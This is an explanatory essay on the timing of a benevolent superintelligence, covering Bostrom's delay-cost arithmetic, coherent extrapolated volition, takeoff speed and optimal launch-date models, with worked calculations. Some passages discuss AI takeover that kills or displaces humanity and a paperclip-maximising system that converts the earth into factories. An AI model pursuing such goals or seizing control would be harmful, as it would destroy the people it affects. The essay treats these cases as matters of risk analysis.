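# Would a Benevolent Superintelligence Want to Exist Sooner, and Could Self-Improving AI Make It Arrive Fast?

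## The argument and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Most writing on the subject concerns the enormous harm such a system might do if it had the wrong goals. A narrower debate concerns timing, on the assumption that the goals are right. If a superintelligence worked for the good of humanity, each year without it would mean losses, such as deaths from diseases it could have cured. Its own aims would then give it reason to wish it had existed sooner. AI that helps to build better AI might bring it about quickly, unless limits on chip production, electricity and computing time for experiments slow the process.

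This argument combines ideas from four people. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines would lead to a series of ever better ones. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out how much is lost by delaying advanced technology if all possible future people count. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a definition of what a machine meant to help humanity should aim for. In 2010 Roko, a user of the forum LessWrong, suggested that such a machine might have reason to punish people who could have hastened its creation but did not.

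Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. A benevolent superintelligence ranks outcomes by how much they benefit humanity in the long run.
2. Other things being equal, humanity benefits more the earlier such a system exists.
3. A benevolent superintelligence would therefore rank its own earlier existence above its later existence.
4. Recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next, can make its arrival fast.

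If the premises are true, it follows that a benevolent superintelligence would prefer to exist sooner, but not that it could affect when it arrives before it exists. The clause "other things being equal" is also important, because the argument compares only worlds in which a benevolent system arrives, early or late. People deciding how fast to build one must also consider worlds in which haste produces something else.

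In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) gives two reasons for wanting superintelligence sooner. The first is that it could help with disease, poverty, environmental destruction and ageing. He finds it hard to think of any problem it could not solve or at least help to solve. The second assumes that humanity will one day face the risks of both superintelligence and some other dangerous technology, such as advanced nanotechnology in the hands of armies or terrorists. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive it unaided and then face superintelligence as well, whereas a superintelligence that came first and went well could help with the nanotechnology. He concludes that overall risk is lowest if people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". These aims can conflict, because care takes time.

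The main objection to the claim about speed is physical, and it takes two forms.

- **Supply.** AI systems run on chips, in data centres that draw electricity. Fabs, the factories that make the chips, take years to build, and so do power plants. However good the software becomes, the stock of computing power can then grow only slowly.
- **Experiments.** AI researchers find out whether an idea works by training and testing models, and this uses up research compute, the computing power that goes to experiments and not to training final models or serving users. A million tireless artificial researchers would still have to share the same machines.

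Anyone who expects physical limits to set the pace has to show both that AI progress depends on experiments and that new fabs and power plants are slow to build. If AI could find much better algorithms by reasoning alone, slow construction would matter far less, because the improved software would run on existing chips. If new fabs and power plants could be built in months, the need for experiments would hold research back only briefly.

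### Superintelligence, benevolence and obedience

The definition of superintelligence requires breadth as well as a high level of ability. Bostrom's 2003 definition included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, and left open whether a superintelligence would run on one computer, a network or cultured brain tissue. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, does not qualify because it was good at only one game. Corporations and the scientific community do not qualify either. They achieve things that no single person could, but they are too loosely joined to count as one intellect, and an ordinary individual does better at many tasks, such as holding a live conversation. A program that outdid every human chip designer but could do nothing else would also be too narrow to qualify, although it might greatly affect how soon a superintelligence arrived.

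The definition does not specify a superintelligence's goals, so it might want to serve humanity, serve one person, or make as many paperclips as possible. "Benevolent" adds the requirement that the system's own goal is the good of humanity. Two weaker properties are often mistaken for benevolence.

One of them is obedience. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals regardless of the harm to others, from social alignment, in which its goals take into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a developer named Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people engaged on a social network. It does so, political polarisation rises sharply, and Mark changes nothing. The system is directly aligned because it does what Mark wants, but it is not socially aligned. Bostrom had raised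 the same worry on a larger scale, that the builders of a superintelligence might have it serve only themselves or whoever paid for the work. A purely obedient system does not itself care about humanity's long-run benefit. If its operator did not care when it arrived, it would not care either, and the argument about timing would not apply to it.

Social alignment falls slightly short of benevolence. Korinek and Balwit define it by the broader goals of society, and a society can be wrong about its own good or give little thought to people living a thousand years from now. They also concede that the ideal form, which would weigh everyone's welfare exactly, can't be achieved in practice.

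The other weaker property is the absence of harmful goals. The paperclip maker has no wish to hurt anybody, but people are not part of its goal, and it converts the earth into factories to make paperclips. A tamer system might answer questions and want nothing else. Neither is benevolent. The paperclip maker would also prefer to start earlier, because more time means more paperclips, so preferring to exist sooner is not a sign of benevolence. Benevolence matters because it gives people a reason to share that preference.

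The premise about long-run benefit requires a benevolent goal to last, and Bostrom argues briefly that it would. An agent judges its options, including changing its goal, by its current goal. A system that wants humanity to flourish can foresee that it would help less if it stopped wanting this, so it has reason to keep the goal. The argument applies to a system with one clearly identified top goal. Bostrom grants that human beings are not built that way, and a superintelligence need not be either.

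### Coherent extrapolated volition

"The good of humanity" is too vague to serve as a goal for a machine. The best-known attempt to make it definite is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would not help him, even though he asked for it. In the sense that matters here, Fred wants the box he would choose if he knew what each contained. CEV extends this to everyone and to much harder questions. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had matured together, and it would act where those extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting procedure, not a constitution, so if extrapolated humanity would prefer another arrangement, the procedure is supposed to replace itself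 with that arrangement or shut down.

Yudkowsky's later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, extrapolates the wishes of all humans now alive and leaves out the dead, animals and any minds that may exist elsewhere. Yudkowsky argues that if the living would on reflection care about animals, their extrapolated wishes will protect animals anyway, and that "everyone alive" is a simple rule that rival parties could agree on without a fight. A reader's comment below the page disputes that this rule is so natural. Other people could argue for weighting by present influence, or for including every human who has ever lived, or future generations, and the commenter sees no option that stands out enough to end the quarrel.

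People's extrapolated wishes may not converge. A weak and confused preference among 60% of humanity could lose to a strong and clear one among 10%, because CEV is not a simple majority vote. Where people stay divided, the AI is supposed to leave the matter open. Arbital contrasts pizza toppings, on which nobody expects agreement, with being turned into paperclips, which nearly everyone would want to prevent. In 2004 Yudkowsky also wanted the system to require far more agreement to steer humanity towards a particular future than to block one, although he moved this rule out of the core design in the same essay. If extrapolated wishes proved too chaotic to read at all, a young system was supposed to stop and call a programmer.

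A system that followed CEV would therefore favour its own earlier arrival only if humanity's extrapolated wishes agreed that earlier was better, and they might not. The two texts also differ on when to attempt CEV. By the time of the restatement, Yudkowsky thought it was too hard a target for the first advanced AI, which should instead carry out some limited task. Under that plan, a fully benevolent superintelligence would come after this more limited AI.

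### Who counts: arrival in 2030 or in 2040

The meaning of "long-run benefit" depends on whose benefit we count. Suppose superintelligence could arrive in 2030, with a 20% chance of a disaster that kills everyone, or in 2040, after ten more years of safety work, with a 10% chance. If there is no disaster, it does everything its supporters hope for.

The chance of success is 80% in 2030 and 90% in 2040. Write *V* for the value of a success in 2030 and *d* for the share of that value which ten years of waiting forfeit. The two dates are equally good when

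0.8 × *V* = 0.9 × *V* × (1 − *d*),

which gives *d* = 1/9, or about 11%. Waiting is worth it unless it forfeits more than a ninth of what is at stake.

On the impersonal view, possible future people count in judging outcomes, including people who will exist only if we act in a certain way. The entire future is therefore at stake. If a good future lasted a million years at a steady level, ten years would be one part in 100,000 of it, so 2040 is clearly the better date. The answer changes only if waiting exposes humanity to other existential risks, which are risks of extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. If nanotechnology or something like it had more than an 11% chance of causing such a catastrophe between 2030 and 2040, the earlier date would be better.

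The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist. Their remaining years of life are then at stake, and those who die while waiting lose all of the gain. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it. The second figure assumes that people keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country for life. Arrival in 2030 gives an expected 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years. For arrival in 2040, the simplest assumption, which his timing model also makes, is that people face a constant yearly risk of death until then. With 40 years of life expectancy, that risk is 1 in 40, and about 22% of people die during the wait. Including the years they live in the meantime, the expected total is about 990 years, so 2030 is the better date on these figures.

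However, the result depends heavily on that constant risk. Real death rates are low in youth and climb steeply with age, so a population with 40 years left on average loses far fewer than one person in 40 each year. Bostrom's own figure is 170,000 deaths worldwide per day. Over ten years, that is about 620 million people, a little under 8% of the world's roughly eight billion and below the threshold of one ninth. The calculation then gives about 1,170 expected years for 2040 and the same 1,120 for 2030, so waiting is slightly better.

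An average over everyone alive also hides a conflict of interest. An 85-year-old woman, who is quite likely to die within ten years, does better with arrival in 2030, while a healthy 20-year-old, whose risk over the decade is below 1%, does better with 2040. So the answer depends on whether future people count and, if they do not, on how one weighs the old and the sick against the young. Bostrom limits his 2026 analysis to existing people, and in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he warns that the best date all things considered also depends on other important factors.

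CEV has the same problem. If its base includes only living people, the system would care about future generations only as much as living people would if they were better informed and more reflective.

### Date of arrival and length of takeoff

The premise about recursive self-improvement concerns speed, and it is easy to read it as a claim about dates. Takeoff is the stretch between AI that can do AI research as well as people and superintelligence. The date of arrival is the date on which that stretch begins plus the time it lasts, and the two can vary separately. Some invented dates show how far apart they can come:

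| Takeoff begins | Takeoff lasts | Superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1 year | 2029 |
| 2028 | 20 years | 2048 |
| 2045 | 1 year | 2046 |
| 2045 | 20 years | 2065 |

Even a very strong argument for a short takeoff doesn't establish when superintelligence will arrive, because the date also depends on when the takeoff starts. A one-year takeoff that begins in 2045 would produce superintelligence before a twenty-year takeoff that begins in 2028. Bostrom had a late, short takeoff in mind in 2003, when he thought that reaching human-level AI from the technology of the day would be much harder than getting from there to superintelligence. He wrote that the wait might be long and that the final stage might take a matter of days.

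The term "slow takeoff" adds to the confusion, because many people use it to mean a smooth takeoff, without sudden jumps. In the forum post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, the writer recalls thinking for a long time that the term meant more calendar time, and suspects that a smooth takeoff would on average take less.

Sources disagree about whether an early start makes a long takeoff more or less likely. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* includes a scenario in which AI fully automates AI research only by the end of 2045, and it expects a slower takeoff in that scenario than after an early start. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* bases its case on the opposite view, that a slow takeoff is more likely if it begins soon. If automating AI research takes until 2045, the remaining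 steps may be hard as well, which would lengthen the takeoff. But by 2045 the world may also have far more chips for a newly capable AI to use at once, which would shorten it. The second text also claims that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, so people should accept an earlier start in exchange for a longer takeoff. That trade makes sense only if an earlier start leads to a longer takeoff, and Forethought expects it to lead to a shorter one.

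## What delay costs when all future people count

Stars give off energy whether or not anyone uses it. If an advanced civilisation could support vast numbers of people on that energy, then for every year its arrival is delayed, the lives people could have lived in that year are lost. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many lives that is.

He counts only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and takes it to hold about 10¹³ stars. On one estimate, a planet-sized computer built with advanced nanotechnology could get 10⁴² operations a second out of each star. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ operations a second or fewer, and simulating a person's surroundings would add little. The supercluster could therefore run

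10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

simulated people at a time. If each of them lives for a century, a century's delay costs 10³⁸ lives. For readers who doubt that a computer could host a person at all, he adds a lower estimate. With ten billion biological humans around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people.

Bostrom also gives the loss per second, and one of his figures is a little high. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so 10³⁸ lives a century is roughly 3 × 10²⁸ a second. He rounds this up to 10²⁹ and later writes "more than" 10²⁹. His biological figure, over ten trillion lives a second, is correct. The error doesn't affect his argument, since his two estimates already differ by a factor of 10¹⁵ and he relies only on both being huge.

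The argument also assumes that the future lives would be worth living, which he considers a modest assumption. It does not depend on utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Someone who also values friendship, character or beauty will reach the same result, as long as they don't count one person's good for less because many others are well off, or any good for less because it comes later.

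It would seem to follow that hastening technology is about the best thing anyone could do. Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, because humanity might never reach the stars at all, and the same enormous numbers apply to that loss. Suppose that a good future would end on a fixed date *T* years from now and that each year of it is worth as much as any other. A delay of *d* years then removes *d* of them. If the chance of getting there is *p*, the expected number of good years is *p* × (*T* − *d*). A delay that raises the chance from *p* to *p* + *x* is worth having as long as

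*d* < *T* × *x* ÷ (*p* + *x*).

Let *T* be a billion years and *x* one percentage point. Raising the chance of success from 99% to 100% then justifies a delay of up to ten million years. The limit is about 12 million years for a rise from 80% to 81%, and about 91 million for a rise from 10% to 11%. Bostrom says one percentage point is worth "over 10 million years", which is right for a future of a billion years and cautious if galaxies last for several billion. The number of people per star cancels out of the formula because it multiplies the loss from delay and the loss from extinction equally, so only the length of the future matters.

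He concludes that a utilitarian should put safety first and shortens the rule to "Minimize existential risk!" The premise that humanity benefits more the earlier a benevolent superintelligence exists still holds, but only just. Between two worlds with equal risk, the earlier arrival is better, and even on the biological estimate one second's delay prevents several thousand times as many lives as there are people today. But a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by more than about one part in a billion. An optimiser of long-run benefit would therefore give speed almost no weight whenever haste raises the risk.

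### If the danger never ends

The ten-million-year figure depends on the future lasting a billion years. The philosopher David Thorstad questions that assumption in *High Risk, Low Reward*. According to a forum *Summary* of the paper, high existential risk makes reducing it look urgent, but if the risk stays high in later centuries, humanity is also less likely to reach them.

If humanity faces a 10% risk of extinction every century, with or without superintelligence, it can expect to last a little under 1,000 years. Raising the chance of a good launch from 80% to 81% would then justify a delay of about 12 years, compared with 12 million years in the earlier case. Speed and safety become comparably important, and one would have to weigh them case by case.

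Bostrom's conclusion therefore holds only if there is a so-called time of perils, a dangerous period that humanity can survive and leave behind. People who expect a benevolent superintelligence to protect humanity for good already believe this, so the large figure holds for them. Someone who doubts that any technology could bring lasting safety should expect much less from a superintelligence, whether it comes early or late.

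### The risk that builds up while waiting

So far, the only loss from delay has been time. But humanity could also die out during the wait, for example in a plague that a superintelligence would have prevented. Such dangers are state risks, which come from remaining in a vulnerable condition and add up for as long as it lasts. Launching a superintelligence is a transition risk, which humanity takes once. In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom cites a minimalist model by Binder (2021) of the tradeoff between the two risks.

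Let *h* be the background hazard, the yearly probability of extinction during the wait, and let *p* be the probability that a superintelligence launched now would go well. Humanity's overall chance of success is the probability that it survives until the launch times the probability that the launch then goes well. Another year of waiting lowers the first by the proportion *h*, while safety work during that year raises the second by some proportion *g*. Waiting improves the overall chance while *g* is larger than *h* and stops helping when the two are equal.

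Suppose the launch risk starts at 20% and shrinks at a steady rate of 10% a year, while the background hazard is 0.1% a year. In the first year, *p* rises from 80% to almost 82%, a proportional gain of 2.4%, which far exceeds the background hazard. After 30 years, the launch risk is down to 1%, and another year of work would raise *p* by only 0.1%. That gain only matches the background hazard, so it is time to launch. With a background hazard of 1% a year, that point comes after eight years, when the launch risk is still 9%.

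| Years of waiting | Launch risk | Overall chance of success, hazard 0.1% a year | Overall chance of success, hazard 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 8 | 9% | 90% | 84% |
| 30 | 1% | 96% | 73% |
| 60 | 0.05% | 94% | 55% |

If launch risk shrinks at a steady rate *k*, and catastrophe from other causes occurs at a rate *h* during the wait, the best time to launch is when launch risk has fallen to *h* ÷ (*h* + *k*), whatever the starting risk. A government that fears its own destruction in a war will set *h* higher than humanity as a whole should, so it will accept a more dangerous launch.

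Binder leaves out the value of the time lost by waiting, which can be added as a further hazard. With a billion good years ahead, each year of waiting forfeits a billionth of them, so waiting stops being worthwhile when *g* equals *h* plus one billionth. A background hazard of 0.1% is a million times larger than that billionth. On the impersonal view, then, nearly the whole case for an early launch comes from the danger of waiting, and the lives that Bostrom counted as lost with each second of delay hardly affect the best launch date.

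The main empirical question is then how large the background hazard is. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk*, a course project from 2022, uses estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, and the risks from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at about 1 in 1,000 each. These add up to roughly 0.003% a year. He worries far more about new technologies, and puts the risk over the century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, another 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers, and 1 in 50 for other human-made risks. Together these come to about 8%, or 0.09% a year if spread evenly, which is close to the lower hazard in the table.

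The project's author guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers this by one percentage point. Starting from 50%, one point is a proportional gain of 2% a year, more than twenty times the background hazard, so waiting is clearly better. Both numbers are guesses, but safety research would have to be over twenty times less productive than the author supposes to reverse this conclusion.

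Spreading the 8% evenly is a simplification, because the danger rises in steps as new technologies arrive. A superintelligence that came before them could help with each one, as Bostrom argued for nanotechnology in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. But arriving first means arriving sooner, with less safety work done. The 2022 project instead recommends slowing the other dangerous technologies, though it is unclear whether anyone could. That would change the order of arrival without shortening the time for research.

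*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group text on Bostrom's later book on superintelligence, gives a more speculative argument that the background hazard is higher than these estimates. Astronomers can detect around 10²² stars and have found no sign of a civilisation spreading among them. Some step between a lifeless planet and a star-faring civilisation, known as the Great Filter, must therefore be extremely hard. If it lies ahead of humanity, something usually destroys civilisations at about this stage. A hostile superintelligence is a poor candidate because it would probably spread through space itself and be as visible as its makers, so the danger would have to be something else.

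This would strengthen the case for haste, but the filter may just as well lie in the past, perhaps at the origin of life. One reader in the discussion thought the known risks were much too small to explain why we see no other civilizations, and took this as evidence that the filter is behind us. Another pointed out that an AI could destroy its makers and then not spread into space. The absence of visible civilizations is some reason to doubt low estimates of background risk, but I don't expect it to settle when a superintelligence should be launched.

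### Speeding up everything at once

Binder's model treats superintelligence as the only way out of danger, but ordinary progress might also lead to safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, suppose that the yearly hazard depends on the level of technology, and that humanity has to pass through some dangerous levels to reach safer ones. Faster progress then shortens the time spent at each dangerous level. This may raise the yearly risk for a while, but it lowers the total risk if technology eventually makes humanity safe. If it never does, catastrophe is certain no matter how fast technology advances.

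In one of their worked cases, the hazard is 0.1% a year and growing by 2% a year, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. A sudden leap ten years ahead skips ten years of hazard and raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By Bostrom's measure, that gain is worth at least seven million years of delay. Speed is very valuable in this case, almost entirely because it makes humanity safer.

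They also suggest that risk could rise and later fall, as some kinds of pollution have done. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so a sensible government spends more on protection.

The result applies when protective and dangerous technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of long-run survival drops from a positive number to zero. Speeding up superintelligence without speeding up safety research looks more like the second case.

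Their result also changes if the danger comes from making discoveries rather than from living with them. If doubling the pace of discovery doubles the yearly risk, humanity runs twice the risk for half the time, and the total risk stays the same. If the yearly risk more than doubles, faster discovery raises the total. The danger of launching a superintelligence comes from making a discovery, so the general case for faster growth does not apply to it.

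Toby Ord raises a different difficulty in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). Whether advancing every kind of progress by one year does any good depends on what eventually ends humanity. An end with an external cause, such as the death of the sun, would come on the same date regardless, but an end caused by progress itself, for instance through a weapon that people are bound to invent, would also come a year earlier.

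Ord puts this into a formula in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. Suppose a year of human life is worth 1 unit today and 1,000 units just before humanity ends. If the end date is fixed, making everything else happen a year earlier removes a year at today's level and adds one at the final level, a gain of 999. If the end also comes a year earlier, humanity loses a year at today's level and gets nothing in return, a loss of 1. Neither result depends on how long the future lasts, whereas reducing existential risk gains more the longer the future is. Ord allows an exception if the skipped year would have carried its own risk of catastrophe, the effect Trammell and Aschenbrenner rely on.

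Delay loses value in Bostrom's calculation because stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. If a civilisation instead lived on resources that lasted until someone used them, starting later would mean finishing later, with just as many good years in between. The premise that earlier is better would then fail even between worlds with equal risk. Ord's argument does not refute the premise, however, because it concerns progress as a whole, and he accepts that advancing particular kinds of progress can do great good. An early superintelligence that removed the human-made causes of extinction would change when humanity's history ends.

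### What survives an AI takeover

The calculations above count a failed launch as the loss of everything. Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI and its economic effects, objects that an asteroid strike could leave no civilisation behind, but AI systems that killed or displaced humanity might build one of their own. If those systems had experiences or preferences that mattered morally, a utilitarian would have to count them. Bostrom's 2003 wording leaves room for this, because it concerns the fate of intelligent life originating on Earth, which in a broad sense would include AI systems built by humans. So the case for delay must also assume that a future run by such systems would be much worse than one that went well for humans.

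Barnett thinks people who favour delay rarely argue for this premise and tend to rely on a preference for the human species. He grants that a takeover would be a disaster for everyone alive at the time, and that a utilitarian could defend delay by showing that the AI systems would lack consciousness or would cause great suffering.

The objection removes the impersonal case for safety only if the AI-run future is, in expectation, almost exactly as valuable as success, or more valuable. Let *f* be the value of the AI-run future as a share of the value of success. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point then gains 1 − *f* percentage points of value. In a billion-year future, that reduction is worth about a million years of delay if *f* is 0.9, and about 10,000 years if *f* is 0.999.

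Barnett answers that an AI civilisation might be far better or far worse by utilitarian standards, that nobody knows which, and that he sees no reason to start from either assumption. Readers replied that equal value is itself a strong claim and needs evidence. One of them argued that people share genes and a culture with the next generation, which makes its values likely to resemble theirs, while nothing comparable ties an AI system to human values. Barnett countered that real AI systems learn from human data and are not random minds. Another reply was that philosophers have not settled whether AI systems can have morally important experiences or preferences.

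The objection exposes a gap in the usual argument, but ignorance alone does not make the expected values equal. A future without conscious beings would be worth nothing to a utilitarian, and a real chance of that outcome lowers *f* unless some other possibility is good enough to offset it. The objection also has less force when applied to a benevolent superintelligence, which would count the loss of humanity as a failure however well humanity's successors lived.

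### A preference for sooner

All of this gives a life in a million years the same weight as a life today. Economists often apply a discount rate, which gives benefits less weight the later they come. Some of their reasons are practical. Later generations may be richer and need the money less, or may not exist. Another reason is pure time preference, which gives a benefit less weight merely because it comes later.

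Even a low discount rate changes the result greatly. At 1% a year, a person living 1,000 years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a person living today. Raising the chance of success from 80% to 81% then justifies a delay of only about 15 months, compared with 12 million years without discounting. At 0.1% a year, it justifies about 12 years. Bostrom writes that his argument can accommodate some time-discounting. That may be true of his claim that the waste is enormous, but safety takes overwhelming priority over speed only if the rate is very close to zero.

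In Binder's model, the discount rate is added to the background hazard, provided that life before the launch is worth little compared with what follows success. With a hazard of 0.1%, a discount rate of 1% shortens the best wait in the earlier example from 30 years to seven. In his 2026 paper, however, Bostrom finds that for people alive today, discounting favours waiting if success would make their lives longer but no better, because the risk of dying comes long before the extra years.

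Ord rejects pure time preference for questions about humanity's future. People may prefer their own treats now, but in experiments they are roughly indifferent to when someone else, including a descendant, receives a benefit. He adds that there are strong moral reasons to treat people equally whenever they live, and that most moral philosophers agree. A superintelligence might still learn to be impatient if it inferred what is good from how people spend their own money, but it would have little reason to be impatient if it inferred this from what people want for others.

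## What delay costs the people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. These deaths count for almost nothing compared with a billion years of possible future, but they are the main harm from waiting for anyone who cares only about people who already exist. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom works out what follows from that view, comparing humanity to a heart patient considering a risky operation. The surgery could kill the patient today, but without it the disease soon will, and a patient who waits for a better surgeon may die first.

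### Launch now or never

In the simplest version of the problem, the only options are to launch a superintelligence today or never. Bostrom puts the average person's remaining life at 40 years without one and 1,400 with one. The 40 is roughly life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age of the world's population (a little over 30). The 1,400 corresponds to a yearly risk of death of about 0.07%, since 1 ÷ 0.0007 is about 1,400.

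Suppose the launch kills everyone with probability *x* and otherwise succeeds. It raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

The general formula also allows for life getting better. Write *m*₀ for the yearly risk of death before the launch and *m*₁ for the risk after a success, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching is then the better bet if

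*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

If life after a success were twice as good as life now, the limit would rise to 98.6%.

These limits depend on superintelligence defeating ageing. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the acceptable risk would drop to 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. The limits also depend on everyone getting the treatment, as one reader of the paper's forum version pointed out. If only one person in ten got it, people would live another 176 years on average and the limit would be 77%, but the other nine would risk death for no benefit.

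### How long to wait

The more realistic choice is when to launch. Waiting a year allows safety research to make the launch less dangerous, and people get to live through that year. But some of them die before the launch, though they lose the 1,400 years only if the launch would have succeeded.

Suppose a launch today would carry a 50% risk, and that safety work shrinks the risk by 10% of its current level each year. The first year of waiting takes about five percentage points off the risk. Meanwhile one person in 40 dies, and half of those deaths would have happened anyway in a failed launch, so the cost is only 1.25 points. Waiting is clearly worthwhile. As the risk *p* falls, each further year removes less of it, and the people who die waiting lose a better chance of success. The two sides balance when

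0.10 × *p* + 1/1,400 = (1 − *p*) ÷ 40.

The term 1/1,400 is the year lived while waiting, as a share of a 1,400-year life. Solving for *p* gives a risk of about 19%, and safety work lowers the risk to that level after about nine and a half years.

Bostrom's Appendix A has an exact solution for the best waiting time *t*:

*t* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p*₀ is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which the risk shrinks, and ln is the natural logarithm. He takes "10% a year" to mean that a risk of 50% is 45% a year later, which is a continuous rate of about 10.5%. The formula then gives 9.4 years and a remaining risk of 18.6%, in good agreement with the rougher calculation. Expected remaining life rises from 700 years with an immediate launch to about 910.

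A selection from his results shows how the best wait varies:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

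The 31 years in the top row corrects a misprint in Bostrom's table, which gives 14.3 years, the same as in the cell beside it. A reader who recomputed the table found that Bostrom's formula gives 31.4. The best wait is short when safety progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, and often also when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Long waits are best when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but not negligible.

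However, most of these waits are too short, because they assume the same constant 1-in-40 yearly risk of death that distorted the comparison of 2030 with 2040. The true death rate is about 0.8% a year. If it climbs to about 1% over the next two decades as the people now alive grow older, the same balancing rule puts the best launch date in the worked example about 17 years away, when the launch risk has fallen to around 8%. With a starting launch risk of 20%, the best wait grows from eight months to about ten years. So Bostrom's finding that the best delay is usually under ten years depends a good deal on the assumption of a constant death rate.

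### Impatience, better lives and the worst off

At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years are worth only about 33, and 40 years are worth about 18. This lowers the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice from 97% to 44%. In the worked example, the best wait lengthens from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If safety work reduced the risk by only 1% a year, discounting would change the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

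A higher discount rate instead shortens the best wait if success makes life much better as well as longer, because an impatient person wants the better life to begin soon. If life is twice as good after a success, the best wait in the worked example falls from 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5% to 6.7 years at 3% and 5.7 years at 5%.

A better future after launch justifies a shorter wait, but only up to a point. Once nearly all the value comes after the launch, the best date depends on the chance of reaching that future alive, and increasing the value further no longer changes the date. In the worked example, with a 3% discount rate, even an infinitely good future would justify waiting about three and a half years.

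Bostrom also accounts for people's caution about risking their lives. Few people would toss a coin that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails, which suggests that they value the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth. He uses health economics estimates of how quickly the value of extra years declines, and this raises the best wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years if life is twice as good and the discount rate is 3%.

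Some moral views give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, and Bostrom argues that these views favour an earlier launch. This is because the old and the sick may not live to see a later one, and people whose lives are miserable have less to lose if the launch fails. He also finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

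What Bostrom calls the "full cup" view leads to the opposite conclusion. On this view, a person who has lived about 70 years has had a full life and gains little from living longer, so the old have little to gain from a launch, while the young could lose most of a normal life. Bostrom rejects the view, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would have given up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but much weaker evidence about the value of living to 900.

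### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research has made steady progress so far. Bostrom thinks it would speed up once a system capable of superintelligence existed, because researchers could test that system directly and use its abilities in their work. He therefore splits the wait into the time before such a system exists and a deliberate pause before its release.

In one of his scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for the five years after that. A risk of 50% at the start of the pause falls to about 26% after 1.3 years, when he would launch. By the balancing rule used earlier, waiting another year would lower the risk by only 1.3 percentage points, which is less than the loss of about 1.8 points from deaths at his constant rate.

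If safety work before the pause is slow, it can also make sense to reach the pause sooner. In one case Bostrom models, the system would take ten years to build, and risk would fall by 5% a year in the meantime. With a starting risk of 20% or 50%, the best plan in his model is to skip those ten years if possible and then pause for 1.3 years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

He chose these rates for illustration, and nobody has measured how much safer a finished system becomes in its first few months of study. The length of the pause also depends on the death rate he assumed. At the actual rate of 0.8%, another year's deaths would subtract about 0.6 points instead of 1.8, so the pause in this scenario should continue.

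Competition may prevent even the shorter pause. A leading developer could use its lead to take extra precautions, but Bostrom estimates that present leads are only a few months. A pause of more than a year would then need cooperation between rivals or government action, which has its own risks. For example, development could move to less scrupulous countries, or computing power could accumulate and cause a sudden jump when the pause ended. Bostrom adds that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

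In practice, nobody would know exactly how dangerous the system was. Bostrom therefore adds tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best plan is then to launch early after repeated passes and wait longer after failures. In the scenario above, the expected pause ranges from 1.4 years for a system with a true risk of 1% to 8.9 years for one with a true risk of 99%. This plan helps only if the people in charge are willing to wait when a test goes badly.

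### Whose interests, and whose consent

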